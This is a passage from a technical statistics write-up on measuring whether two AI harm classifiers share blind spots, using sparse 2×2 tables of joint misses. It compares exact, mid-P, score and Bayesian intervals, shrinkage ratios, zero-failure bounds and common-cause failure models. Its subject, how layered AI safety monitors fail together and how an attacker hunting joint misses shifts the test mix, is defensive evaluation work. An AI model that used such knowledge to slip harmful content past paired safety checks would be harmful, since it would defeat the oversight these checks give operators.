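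The mid-P interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, but it usually comes close. In Agresti's trials with two groups of 10, its coverage averaged 97.0% with a minimum of 93.8%, and its typical length was 118, about half the exact interval's 228. Coverage can be slightly lower with Table A's totals. It is about 93% if the true odds ratio is 4.1, just above the interval's upper end for an empty cell. *Accurate Parametric Inference for Small Samples* (2009) also supports the method, because its refined likelihood calculation, which makes no explicit use of the half, gave fairly similar results in an artificial example.

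With no joint misses, the upper end of the mid-P interval equals the exact one-sided 95% limit, because both are the value at which the chance of an empty cell is 5%. A developer can therefore quote 4.0 or 50 with the full 95% guarantee, but only if they decided before the test to report just an upper limit.

For a given odds ratio, the Baptista–Pike interval counts a result at either end of the distribution as extreme if it is no more likely than the observed one. The interval excludes the odds ratio if the probabilities of these results add up to less than 5%. It has the same guarantee as Cornfield's interval but is usually shorter, because it doesn't reserve 2.5% for each end. It also has a mid-P version.

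The score interval comes from a chi-squared test. For each ψ, the tester finds the table of expected counts, a*, b*, c* and d*, that has the observed totals and an odds ratio of ψ. The interval contains every ψ for which

(a − a*)² × (1/a* + 1/b* + 1/c* + 1/d*) ≤ 3.84

In Table B, the two sides are equal when a* is about 1.95, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 46. In Table A, the upper end is 4.5.

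In Agresti's 1999 comparison, again with two groups of 10, the score interval's coverage averaged 95.5%, with a minimum of 91.0%. *The Yates, Conover, and Mantel statistics in 2×2 tables revisited* (Martín Andrés, Álvarez Hernández and Gayá Moreno, 2023) studies versions that first shrink the difference between a and a* by half a case. These approximate the exact method and are similarly conservative. The standard version would raise the upper limits to 6.2 and 79, above even the exact ones.

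The profile-likelihood interval contains every odds ratio whose likelihood, calculated with the miss rates that best fit that odds ratio, is close enough to the maximum. Its upper ends are only 2.4 for Table A and 28 for Table B, which overstates the precision because the usual cut-off relies on a large-sample approximation that fails when the best-fitting odds ratio is 0, the edge of the possible range. If the true odds ratio were 2.5, a table with A's totals would have no joint miss 14% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true value.

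Agresti found this interval more erratic than the score interval, with coverage below 92% for 17.3% of the pairs of event rates, compared with 0.2% for the score interval. *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables* reports more false positives from likelihood-ratio tests than from chi-squared tests when event rates are below 10% or above 90%. All the miss rates in Tables A and B are in these ranges.

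The likelihood-ratio test is still better than the z-test that logistic regression software prints beside each coefficient. Nagel, Ruxton and Morrissey (2024, *Classical tests, linear models, and their extensions*) found in simulations that when one group's event rate was close to 0 or 1, the z-test often missed real differences and the likelihood-ratio test detected more of them.

The last column below gives the chance of an empty cell if the true odds ratio were at the interval's upper end. A high percentage means the method excludes odds ratios that could easily have produced the data.

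| 95% interval | Table A | Table B | Chance of no joint miss at the upper end (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 0 to 5.1 | 0 to 68 | 2.5%, 2.5% |
| Baptista–Pike | 0 to 4.7 | 0 to 56 | 3.2%, 3.9% |
| Baptista–Pike mid-P | 0 to 4.7 | 0 to 46 | 3.2%, 6.1% |
| Score | 0 to 4.5 | 0 to 46 | 3.7%, 5.9% |
| Mid-P | 0 to 4.0 | 0 to 50 | 5%, 5% |
| Profile likelihood | 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 28 | 15%, 14% |

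### The median-unbiased estimate

A median-unbiased estimate is supposed to be too high as often as it is too low. For a table with no joint miss, statisticians use the odds ratio ψ that gives the joint-miss cell a 50% chance of being empty, which is the solution of S(ψ) = 2. The estimate is 0.82 for Table A and 8.3 for Table B.

Table B's classifiers again appear strongly dependent, although nothing has been added to the counts. With so few misses, a table with no joint misses is very likely, and the odds ratio has to rise to 8.3 before the probability of that result falls to one half. More joint misses would raise the estimate, so 8.3 is the lowest value it can take with these totals. If the classifiers are independent, the median-unbiased estimate is therefore always too high. Exact median-unbiasedness is impossible when one result is this common.

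The median-unbiased estimate makes a pair with no joint misses look positively dependent whenever independent classifiers would produce a zero more than half the time, which happens when E is below about 0.7. Adding half a case to each cell has the same effect only when E is below about 0.5, so the median-unbiased estimate gives a false impression of dependence for more pairs.

The answer also depends on the software's definition. R Documentation's *Odds ratio estimation and confidence intervals* describes a function that calculates the median-unbiased estimate by the mid-P method. With an empty cell, this estimate is the odds ratio at which half the probability of a zero count equals one half. The probability of a zero count must therefore be 1, so the estimate is 0.

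The estimate for Table B is therefore 0 by maximum likelihood, 4.6 after adding the half, and 0 or 8.3 by two versions of the median-unbiased method. The data give no reason to prefer any of these estimates. Apart from the profile-likelihood interval, the intervals agree much better, all starting at 0 and ending between 46 and 68. As with the added half, a developer should report the interval and leave out the estimate. Ranking pairs by the upper end of the interval would also be a mistake, since Table B's upper end is higher than Table A's only because its classifiers missed fewer cases.

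### What the comparative studies recommend

In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) compared eight intervals for the odds ratio. Like Walter, they enumerated every possible table instead of simulating. Cornfield's exact interval was very conservative in small samples and still quite conservative with 75 people in each group. They recommended the Baptista–Pike mid-P interval for all sample sizes, although no standard software package offered it at the time.

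The main example is a trial of 68 children in cardiac arrest, half of whom received a high dose of epinephrine and half a standard dose. One child in the high-dose group and seven in the standard-dose group survived for 24 hours, giving an odds ratio for death of 8.6. The exact interval runs from 0.97 to 397, the mid-P interval from 1.19 to 200 and the Baptista–Pike mid-P interval from 1.33 to 99. Only the exact interval includes 1, so whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the method.

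*Review of alternative approaches to calculation of a confidence interval* (2013), written for biologists, generally recommends a different method, an unconditional interval based on the score statistic, because its error rate was consistently closest to the nominal rate. The review notes that some scientists may prefer intervals designed to agree with Fisher's exact test, and suggests adding the half when no computer is available. *Two-tailed asymptotic inferences for the odds ratio in prospective and retrospective studies* (Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández, 2019) evaluated 22 approximate methods, and none of the classic ones performed best.

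These recommendations don't transfer directly to good classifiers. Fagerland and colleagues mostly show results for equal groups, whereas the first classifier's misses and catches form groups of 20 and 380 in Table A, and 6 and 394 in Table B. They also judge an interval by how close its coverage is to 95% and how short it is. In a safety test, an upper end that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it might lead the operator to deploy a pair that shares a serious blind spot. Agresti prefers exact methods where somebody must guarantee the error rate, as in drug approval or a lawsuit, and a safety test seems closer to those cases than to ordinary research. The exact interval is therefore the better choice here, even though it is too wide.

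### Whether to treat the miss totals as fixed

The exact and mid-P intervals treat both classifiers' miss totals as fixed, but in an ordinary test the tester chooses only the 400 harmful cases, and the miss totals depend on the classifiers. Fagerland and colleagues say that researchers hardly ever use a design that fixes both totals. The famous exception is Ronald Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, in which four of eight cups had the milk poured first and the taster had to pick out four. A developer would also fix both totals by setting each classifier's threshold so that it misses exactly 5% of the cases in the test set.

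Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to fix the totals anyway. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* summarises both sides. Opponents object that the conditional method discards some information about the association that the totals contain. Supporters reply that the loss is small, and they think it unnatural to judge a result against imaginary tests with quite different totals.

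Fixing both totals loses little information in Tables A and B, as its supporters claim, because the number of cases each classifier missed gives almost no information about whether they missed the same ones. The profile-likelihood interval, which doesn't fix both totals, has upper ends of 2.44 for Table A and 28.2 for Table B. The conditional-likelihood interval, which does fix them, has upper ends of 2.44 and 27.7.

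The greater drawback of conditioning is that it leaves very few possible results. With both totals held at six, Fisher's test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of 0.27%. If the totals vary as they would for independent classifiers that each miss 1.5% of 400 cases, the rate averages a little over 1%, because one joint miss is enough for significance when the totals happen to be low, but this is still far below 5%. Agresti thinks much of the disagreement comes from this conservatism, and that the coarseness of the data affects performance more than conditioning itself does.

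Unconditional methods let at least one of the totals vary, which makes many more results possible. The p-value then depends on the unknown event rates, so the usual approach is to calculate it for every possible rate and take the largest. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, but the largest p-value may come from a miss rate that the data make very unlikely. Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed searching only a very wide confidence interval for the unknown rate, such as a 99.9% interval, and adding 0.001 to the p-value to cover the chance that the true rate lies outside it.

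Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake report in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables* that unconditional tests keep to the stated significance level and generally detect associations more often than Fisher's test in small and moderate samples. In the epinephrine trial, the p-value is 0.028 with an unconditional test and 0.054 with Fisher's. The unconditional interval proposed by Agresti and Yongyi Min runs from 1.19 to 72, while the exact conditional interval runs from 0.97 to 397.

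The gain is less certain for a pair of classifiers. A medical trial that fixes the size of each group has one unknown rate to search over, but a test that fixes only the number of harmful cases has two unknown rates, unless the developer treats the first classifier's total as fixed. Fagerland and colleagues also found that the Agresti–Min interval performed worse than the Baptista–Pike mid-P interval when the groups were unequal or the odds ratio was 5 or more.

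An unconditional method could shorten Table B's interval somewhat, but it can't make up for the shortage of misses. If the true odds ratio were 10, two classifiers that each miss 1.5% of harmful cases would have no joint miss in about 49% of tests with 400 cases. If each classifier's total is fixed at six misses, the figure is 44%.

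## Priors, penalties and shrunken ratios

When a test has too few misses to estimate dependence reliably, a developer can combine its counts with an assumption about how strongly classifiers usually depend on each other. Bayesian statisticians state this assumption as a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before anyone sees the data. The posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A penalty in an ordinary regression has a similar effect, because it counts more heavily against less plausible estimates.

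### Firth's penalty and the half case

David Firth proposed the best-known penalty for logistic regression in 1993. It removes the leading bias from the coefficients, as Haldane's half does for a single table, and it also works on separated data. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) prove that the penalised estimates are always finite. In their basketball example, the Philadelphia 76ers lost their first 17 games of the 2014–15 season, and ordinary software estimated their strength at −19 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845. A routine test on those figures gives no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17 games. Firth's method gives a finite estimate and a usable standard error.

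It seems a natural choice for Tables A and B, but in a fourfold table it turns out to be the half-case correction under another name. Let π₁ be the second classifier's miss rate on the cases that the first one missed, and π₂ its miss rate on the cases that the first one caught. The likelihood is

π₁^a (1−π₁)^b π₂^c (1−π₂)^d

Firth's penalty multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. For a single yes-or-no predictor, the determinant is proportional to π₁(1−π₁)π₂(1−π₂). Multiplying by its square root adds one half to each of the four exponents in the likelihood, so the penalised likelihood is the ordinary likelihood of a table with half a case added to every cell. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) point out this equivalence in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*. The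 estimates are therefore the same as before, 0.54 for Table A and 4.6 for Table B.

Kosmidis and Firth show that the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. In Table B, the fitted probability for the group of 6 cases moves much further than the one for the other 394, which raises the odds ratio.

The same thing can happen without an empty cell. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, reprint a table of 158 heart patients. Two of the 5 with vascular disease had a blood clot, compared with 12 of the other 153, for an odds ratio of 7.8. Firth's method raises it to 8.1, although the penalty is supposed to restrain large estimates. Combining the data with a prior centred on 1 can therefore give an estimate outside the expected range, which runs from 1 to the odds ratio in the data. *Performance of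 Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* calls this Bayesian non-collapsibility. Table B is an extreme case, because its estimate of 4.6 is well outside the range from 0 to 1.

Puhr and colleagues offer a repair called FLAC, which keeps the imaginary half cases but analyses them as a separate group, with the same odds ratio as the real cases and a separate miss rate. The imaginary cases therefore no longer raise the classifiers' miss rates. FLAC gives 0.21 for Table A and 0.63 for Table B, so the better classifiers no longer look dependent.

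The choice of penalty matters much less when every cell has several cases. Puhr and colleagues compared seven methods on 440 heart-surgery patients, 16 of whom had complications, eight with each of two surgical techniques. These totals are close to those of Table A, but no cell was empty. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.7 without a penalty, 5.4 with Firth's, and between 4.9 and 5.6 with four of the others. Only ridge regression, which shrinks estimates the most, gave a much lower ratio of 3.1.

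### Added constants as a prior

A Dirichlet distribution is a prior for several probabilities that sum to 1, such as those of the four cells. It has one parameter per cell, and adding the observed counts to these parameters gives the posterior. Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, therefore describes the parameters as assumed prior observations. Adding half a case to each cell corresponds to assuming two prior observations, spread evenly over the table.

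Spreading the imaginary cases evenly implies that joint misses are as common as joint catches, and that each classifier misses half of all harmful cases. This is implausible for the classifiers in Table B. At their miss rates, independent classifiers would both catch a case over 4,000 times as often as they would both miss one. Adding two imaginary cases to the 388 joint catches makes no practical difference, but the two added to the joint misses make up that cell's entire count.

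Möller and Ahrenfeldt prefer to put a separate prior on the event rate in each group. One prior they use is uniform, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand. In Table B, the second classifier caught all 6 cases that the first one missed, but with this prior its estimated miss rate on them is 1/8, or 12.5%. On the other 394 cases, the estimate is 7/396, or 1.8%. These two estimates give an odds ratio of 7.9, the same as after adding one case to every cell.

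These priors treat the two rates as unrelated. Most people would expect a classifier that misses 6 of 394 cases to do fairly well on another 6 cases, even somewhat harder ones. Separate priors ignore this, so the estimate for the small group starts from 50%, with only 6 cases to bring it down.

### A prior on the odds ratio itself

The developer can instead put one prior on the miss rates and another directly on the log odds ratio. The 400 cases already determine the miss rates fairly well. The conditional likelihood from the exact interval, 1/S(ψ) for a table with no joint miss, does not involve them at all, so with that likelihood

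posterior for ψ ∝ prior for ψ / S(ψ)

A common prior for the log odds ratio is a normal distribution centred on 0, the value under independence. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives 95% probability to odds ratios between 0.14 and 7.1. Log-F priors are also centred on 0 but have heavier tails. Gosho and colleagues give 95% ranges for the odds ratio of 1/39 to 39 under the log-F(2,2) prior and 1/648 to 648 under the log-F(1,1).

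The last row of the next table uses a prior centred on positive dependence, because classifiers built from similar language models probably share misses. The figures for Tables A and B are posterior medians with 95% credible intervals. Each interval contains the odds ratio with 95% probability if the prior is right.

| Prior for the odds ratio | 95% range of the prior | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
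| Normal, centred on 1, SD 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 0.57 (0.10 to 2.5) | 0.90 (0.13 to 5.5) |
| Log-F(2,2) | 0.026 to 39 | 0.33 (0.011 to 2.4) | 0.72 (0.021 to 9.6) |
| Log-F(1,1) | 0.0015 to 648 | 0.15 (0.0003 to 2.1) | 0.45 (0.0009 to 12) |
| Normal, centred on 4.4, SD 1.5 | 0.23 to 83 | 0.76 (0.09 to 4.0) | 2.3 (0.17 to 20) |

(SD is the standard deviation of the log odds ratio.)

For Table B, the normal prior centred on 1 and its posterior are almost the same, so the data have added very little. Depending on the prior, Table B's upper limit ranges from 5.5 to 20, and its median can be above or below 1. Table A's upper limit stays between 2.1 and 4.0, so its data do constrain how strong the dependence can be under any of these priors.

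A wide prior can still influence the estimate. Among the three priors centred on 1, the widest gives the lowest median for both tables and, for Table A, also the lowest upper limit. An empty cell is compatible with any odds ratio near 0, so the data leave the extra weight that a wide prior places there but remove most of the extra weight it places on large odds ratios. Möller and Ahrenfeldt had the same problem when they put a prior on the logarithm of a relative risk. The posterior drifted towards zero and its interval became suspiciously narrow, so they advise caution with the results.

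None of the four priors in the table gives an upper limit near 68, the upper limit of the exact interval for Table B. The exact interval has to keep its coverage for every possible odds ratio, including very large ones to which all four priors assign little probability.

In simulations, the best prior depended on the true odds ratio, which is what the researcher is trying to estimate. Gosho and colleagues compared eight methods on sparse data with true odds ratios of 1, 4 and 16. A prior with an adaptive width had the least bias when the true odds ratio was 1, and log-F priors had less bias when there was a real association. Gosho and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher repeats the calculation under different assumptions.

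### Reporting how much depends on the prior

A developer should publish the prior's range next to the posterior interval. For Table B, the posterior interval for the odds ratio is 0.13 to 5.5, but the prior's range was already 0.14 to 7.1, so the interval comes mostly from the prior. At least one of the priors should be centred on positive dependence, because a prior centred on independence favours the conclusion the operator would like. The developer should also choose the priors before the test, because afterwards it is easy to find one that gives the desired upper limit.

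One can also report the evidence without a prior by giving the ratio S(10)/S(1), the factor by which an empty cell favours independence over an odds ratio of 10. It is 228 for Table A and 2.1 for Table B. A reader who initially thinks the two values are equally likely should give an odds ratio of 10 a probability of about 0.4% after Table A and about 33% after Table B. Readers with other opinions can multiply their own prior odds of independence by the same factor.

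*Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* labels a result "not robust" if its classification changes between the continuity-corrected estimate and the uncorrected or shrunken ones. Developers comparing classifiers could use the same label whenever two reasonable priors put the estimate on opposite sides of 1, as they do for Table B.

### The shrunken ratio in drug safety

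Researchers who monitor drug side effects have dealt with small expected counts on a far larger scale. In 2005 the World Health Organization's database held over 3 million reports of suspected reactions. About 600,000 combinations of a drug and a reaction had occurred at least once, and half of those had occurred no more than twice. Norén gives the example of a new drug with two reports, one of which mentions a common reaction. The expected count is 0.07, and the ordinary confidence interval for the odds ratio excludes 1. Reviewers who relied on that interval would have to investigate nearly every new drug.

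Their solution is to shrink the observed-to-expected ratio a/E towards 1:

shrunken ratio = (a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

The base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio is the information component (IC), which is 0 under independence. *Disproportionality Functions for Pharmacovigilance* (Gauffin, 2025) documents software that takes the interval from a gamma distribution with shape a + 0.5 and rate E + 0.5. This distribution is the posterior for the ratio when the joint count a is Poisson and the ratio has a gamma prior with mean 1.

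| | a/E | Shrunken ratio (95% interval) | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A** | 0 | 0.38 (0.0004 to 1.9) | −1.4 |
| **Table B** | 0 | 0.85 (0.0008 to 4.3) | −0.24 |

Some researchers use a quicker formula for the limits, such as the one in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*. That formula gives upper limits of only 1.5 and 3.3 here, so the gamma distribution is safer when *a* is zero.

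The shrunken ratio moves towards 1 as the classifiers improve, while the half-case odds ratio moves away from it. Here are the two measures for pairs that never miss the same case, again with 400 harmful cases:

| Misses by each classifier | E | Half-case odds ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| 6 (Table B) | 0.09 | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 16 | 0.96 |
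| 1 | 0.0025 | 89 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 801 | 1 |

Both methods add 0.5 to the observed count of joint misses. The shrunken ratio also adds 0.5 to the expected count, so the two added amounts always have a ratio of 1. The half-case correction raises the expected count much less, from 0.09 to 0.12 in Table B.

Norén derives a similar result from a Dirichlet prior that adds imaginary cases in which the two classifiers miss independently at their observed rates. The prior adds enough cases to include half a joint miss, which is about 240 for Table A and 1,900 for Table B. Agresti's smoothing towards independence distributes its cases in the same way but adds only two in total, far too few to pull an empty cell's estimate up to 1.

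### What the shrinkage hides

A value close to 1 can mean that the classifiers are independent or that the test had almost no chance of revealing dependence. In Norén's data, for example, the database had 461 reports on oral polio vaccine among people aged 17 to 69, and 13 reports in that age group that mentioned sudden infant death syndrome, which only affects small children. No report had both, and the expected count was 0.004. The IC was −0.01, close to the value for independence, only because so few joint reports were expected.

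With good classifiers, the shrinkage can hide strong dependence. Suppose joint misses are ten times as common as independence predicts at Table B's miss rates. A test would have 0.9 joint misses on average, and the shrunken ratio would average 2.4 instead of 10. The ratio's interval can hide the dependence too. If neither classifier misses anything, the interval is the same as the prior's, 0.001 to 5.0, and Table B's upper limit of 4.3 is barely lower. The exact interval, by contrast, included the possibility that the second classifier misses 39% of the cases the first one missed, 26 times its usual rate.

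Drug-safety researchers commonly flag a combination when the lower end of the interval is above 1. To be flagged, a table with Table B's totals would need three joint misses, and one with Table A's totals would need four. (Three are enough when E is as small as it is for Table B, although Gauffin says that the count must always exceed three.) Fisher's test needs one fewer in each case, so it detects dependence more often. If the true odds ratio were 10, the shrunken interval would flag dependence in 2% of tests like B and 77% of tests like A, compared with 15% and 92% for Fisher's test.

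These losses are acceptable for someone screening hundreds of thousands of combinations with a few expert reviewers, because every false lead takes time from a real one. Even so, Norén considers a missed signal worse than a false one, because no reviewer ever sees it. A developer with one pair of classifiers doesn't have many false leads to check, and a missed signal is the error that could hurt someone. The shrunken ratio is therefore good for choosing which of many pairs to test further, but it is a poor basis for declaring any of them independent.

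Norén also suggests that a constant smaller than 0.5 may suit smaller data sets. With a constant of 0.1, the ratio is 0.11 for Table A and 0.53 for Table B, so a developer would also have to report which constant they chose.

### Learning the prior from other pairs

A tester who has measured many pairs of classifiers can estimate the prior from them. In medicine, *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* similarly uses the results of the trials in the Cochrane database to work out how far to shrink the result of any one trial. Drug safety has a comparable method, the empirical Bayes geometric mean, which *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* uses alongside the information component.

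Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the usual version, the true log odds ratios of the pairs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, both estimated from the data. If a pair's own log odds ratio is y, with standard error s, its pooled estimate is

(τ²y + s²μ) / (τ² + s²)

A pair with many joint misses has a small s, so it keeps nearly its own value, while a pair with few joint misses moves towards the average. If a table has an empty cell, y and s are undefined, so the tester combines the normal distribution with the exact likelihood, as in the calculation above.

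The prior centred on 4.4 uses the geometric mean of the odds ratios from four real pairs of classifiers. Those ratios were 15.2 for Yang's two judges, 15.9 for Jev and Llama-Guard-3, 1.8 for Shin's auditor and judge on the replies that showed the behaviour, and 0.86 for Yang's rule layer and judge. The standard deviation of their logarithms is 1.5. Pooling would lower the estimate for Yang's two judges from 15 to about 14. It would give Table B an estimate of 2.3, based almost entirely on the other pairs.

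This is reasonable only if the pairs are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could have predicted which would be more dependent. These four pairs are not exchangeable, because the two high values come from pairs of similar classifiers and the two low values from pairs that work in quite different ways. Their average of 4.4 describes neither kind. A developer pairing two language-model judges should pool with other pairs of judges, tested on similar harms with a similar definition of a miss, and keep pairs that combine a rule with a judge separate. Two examples of each kind are too few to estimate how much pairs of that kind vary.

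Pooling enough comparable pairs can reveal average dependence that no single table could. Suppose a tester has 100 pairs with Table B's totals, each tested on its own 400 cases. Independent pairs would produce about 9 joint misses in total, and pairs with an odds ratio of 3 would produce about 26. Those totals are easy to tell apart, even though most of the individual tables would contain a zero either way. The separate test sets are essential. Fifteen classifiers run on the same 400 cases also form over 100 pairs, but one unusually hard case could add a joint miss to dozens of them, so a pooled analysis that treated their tables as separate evidence would greatly understate the uncertainty.

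### Does the prior supply the answer?

In Table B, where a is zero, the posterior median depends mostly on the prior. Different priors give medians from 0.45 to 2.3 on the same data, so a developer could get almost any value by choosing the prior.

But every point estimate for this table has the same problem, including the 0, 4.6 and 8.3 from the methods without a stated prior. The 4.6 depends on a hidden prior that nobody would defend if it were written out, whereas readers can at least dispute a stated one.

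The objection has more force against Bayesian intervals. The exact interval of 0 to 68 does not depend on a prior for the odds ratio, and it keeps its 95% guarantee even if the pair is far more dependent than expected. An operator deciding whether to rely on a pair like B should look at that interval first. The posterior is more useful for decisions that need a probability, such as whether another 2,000 test cases would be worth their cost. For those decisions, the developer should check that each of the priors leads to the same choice.

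## Bounds on joint misses and tests of independence

A test can put an upper limit on the joint miss rate even when it produces no joint misses and barely constrains the odds ratio.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the true joint miss rate is q and the harmful cases are independent of one another. The probability of no joint miss in n cases is then (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this probability is 5%:

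upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the limit, the test would have had at least one joint miss more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. With 400 cases, the exact limit and the approximation both round to 0.75%.

Tables A and B have the same upper limit on the joint miss rate, about 0.75%, because the formula uses only n. This limit is 3.7 times the rate that independence predicts for Table A (0.2%) and 33 times the rate it predicts for Table B (0.0225%). If the joint miss rate were 0.75%, the second classifier would miss 15% of the cases the first one misses at Table A's miss rates, and half of them at Table B's. Either table is still good evidence that less than 1% of harmful cases get past both classifiers.

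The limit is much more stable than the odds ratio. One joint miss would raise the limit from 0.75% to about 1.2%, but it would raise Table B's odds ratio from 0 to 15.6. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* also gives a rule of thumb for 99.9% confidence. That limit is about 6.9/n by the derivation above, or 1.7% for 400 cases.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework, not yet validated, for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. At 95% confidence, showing a failure rate below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The tester sets the highest acceptable rate before the test and treats the claim as unresolved if the upper confidence limit is above it. By this rule, Tables A and B would both support the claim that the joint miss rate is below 1% and leave unresolved the claim that it is below 0.5%.

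Good pairs often fail a demanding test of this kind. Showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.2% requires 1,497 cases without a joint miss. A pair whose true rate is exactly 0.2% would have no joint misses in that many cases only 5% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a method that can still rule out a rate after a joint miss and lets the tester stop at any time. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each case that it won't be a joint miss, at odds that give zero average profit if the true rate is the one to be ruled out. If the stake ever reaches 20, the tester can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Betting the whole stake every time reproduces the zero-failure test, because one joint miss loses the whole stake. Ruling out a rate of 1% this way takes 299 clean cases. Betting half the stake each time takes 595, but a joint miss then adds only about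 138 to the number of clean cases needed.

The usual derivation assumes that every case is equally likely to be missed. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) doubt this for software that estimates shoppers' ages, because a 17-year-old is harder to classify than a 12-year-old. The bound on the average miss rate holds without this assumption. For a given average, a mixture of easy and hard cases is less likely to produce a test with no misses than cases of equal difficulty, so the true confidence is at least 95%.

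Independence between cases matters more. If the 400 cases were 40 attacks in ten near-identical versions each, the test would contain only 40 independent cases and the limit would be 7.2%. The mix of cases must also resemble what the classifiers will face in use, and an attacker who searches for joint misses will change that mix.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold after the test, at the lowest estimated age that still catches every minor, and warn that this may make the software look more reliable than it is. For a single threshold and randomly drawn cases, the 95% limit still holds, because the share of future cases more extreme than all n test cases exceeds that limit only 5% of the time. But a pair of classifiers has two thresholds, and a developer who tries many combinations until no joint misses remain loses the guarantee. The developer should fix both thresholds before the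 test or calculate the bound on new cases.

Raising the threshold to eliminate misses also increases false alarms. In one of their simulations, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues had to raise it to 26.9 years to catch all 600 minors, and the software then also stopped 29% of adults.

### Limits from incomplete data

Sometimes a developer knows only each classifier's miss rate, perhaps because two vendors used different test sets. The joint miss rate must then lie between the Fréchet limits, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

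max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Srivastava recommends these limits unless somebody has demonstrated independence. If we take the observed miss rates as exact, the limits are 0 to 4% for Table A and 0 to 1.5% for Table B. But six misses in 400 cases are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.9%, so the upper limit for Table B should be about that high. The zero-failure bound is much tighter for both tables.

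The upper Fréchet limit is more useful when one classifier has been tested on many cases. If a classifier missed 20 of 10,000 harmful cases, its true miss rate is below 0.29% with 95% confidence. The joint miss rate of any pair that includes it is then also below 0.29% on cases of that kind.

With three or more classifiers, a developer may have tested every pair together but never all of them at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a method for this situation that bounds the probability that every stage of a pipeline of AI agents succeeds, and replacing "succeeds" with "misses" gives a bound for classifiers. Three classifiers can produce eight combinations of misses and catches, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities must be non-negative, sum to 1 and agree with the measured rates. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a sum under such constraints,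 finds the highest and lowest joint miss rates that fit.

Suppose three classifiers each miss 5% of cases and every pair jointly misses 1%. The Fréchet upper limit on the rate at which all three miss together is 5%, but the pairwise rates lower it to 1%, because any case that all three miss is also a joint miss for each pair. A tighter upper limit would require a further assumption.

To allow for sampling error, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each measured rate with an exact confidence interval, dividing the 5% error rate among the intervals. They tried this on four agents running the same model, which all succeeded together on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a guaranteed minimum of 24.6% for this joint rate, and adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.2%. Using the exact binomial formula, I calculate that a direct count of the tasks on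 which all four succeeded gives a higher lower limit, about 50%, so direct counting is better when a developer can run every classifier on the same cases. For a fourfold table, the linear program does not improve on the zero-failure bound.

The alternative is to fit a model of the dependence, which can give badly wrong results if the model is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two distributions for three agents with the same individual and pairwise success rates. All three agents succeeded together 39.2% of the time in one, as a common statistical model predicted, but only 33.0% of the time in the other. When the model was right, its lower limit on this rate was valid in 94–96% of simulations. When it was wrong, the limit was valid in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The linear program's limit was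 valid every time.

### How engineers handle shared failures

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and generators. They often have plenty of data on how frequently one component fails but very little on joint failures. Their standard measure is the beta factor, which Yang describes as the probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. For two similar components that each fail with probability p, a simple version of the model is

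joint failure rate = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers joint failures with a common cause, and the second covers coincidental ones. With Table B's miss rate of 1.5% and a beta of 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.17%, about 7.5 times what independence predicts. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so for good classifiers even a small beta matters more than the product of the miss rates. Table B is consistent with a beta as high as 49%, which would put the joint miss rate at the zero-failure limit of 0.75%.

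*A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) uses a more general model for any number of components. Its parameters, the alpha factors, are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. In the paper's example, a system with four redundant components has 36 recorded failures, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. Maximum likelihood would estimate the chance of a failure involving all four as zero.

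They therefore use a Dirichlet prior. If the analyst's prior guess at a share is t, and the guess is worth s imaginary failures, the estimate is

(observed number + s × t) / (total failures + s)

An analyst who expected 0.5% of failures to involve all four components, and who set s = 10, would arrive at an estimate of 0.1%. A uniform prior gives 2.5%, over twenty times as much. Troffaes and colleagues find this variation rather alarming, so they let the analyst specify ranges for t and s and report the lowest and highest estimates. They consider values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable.

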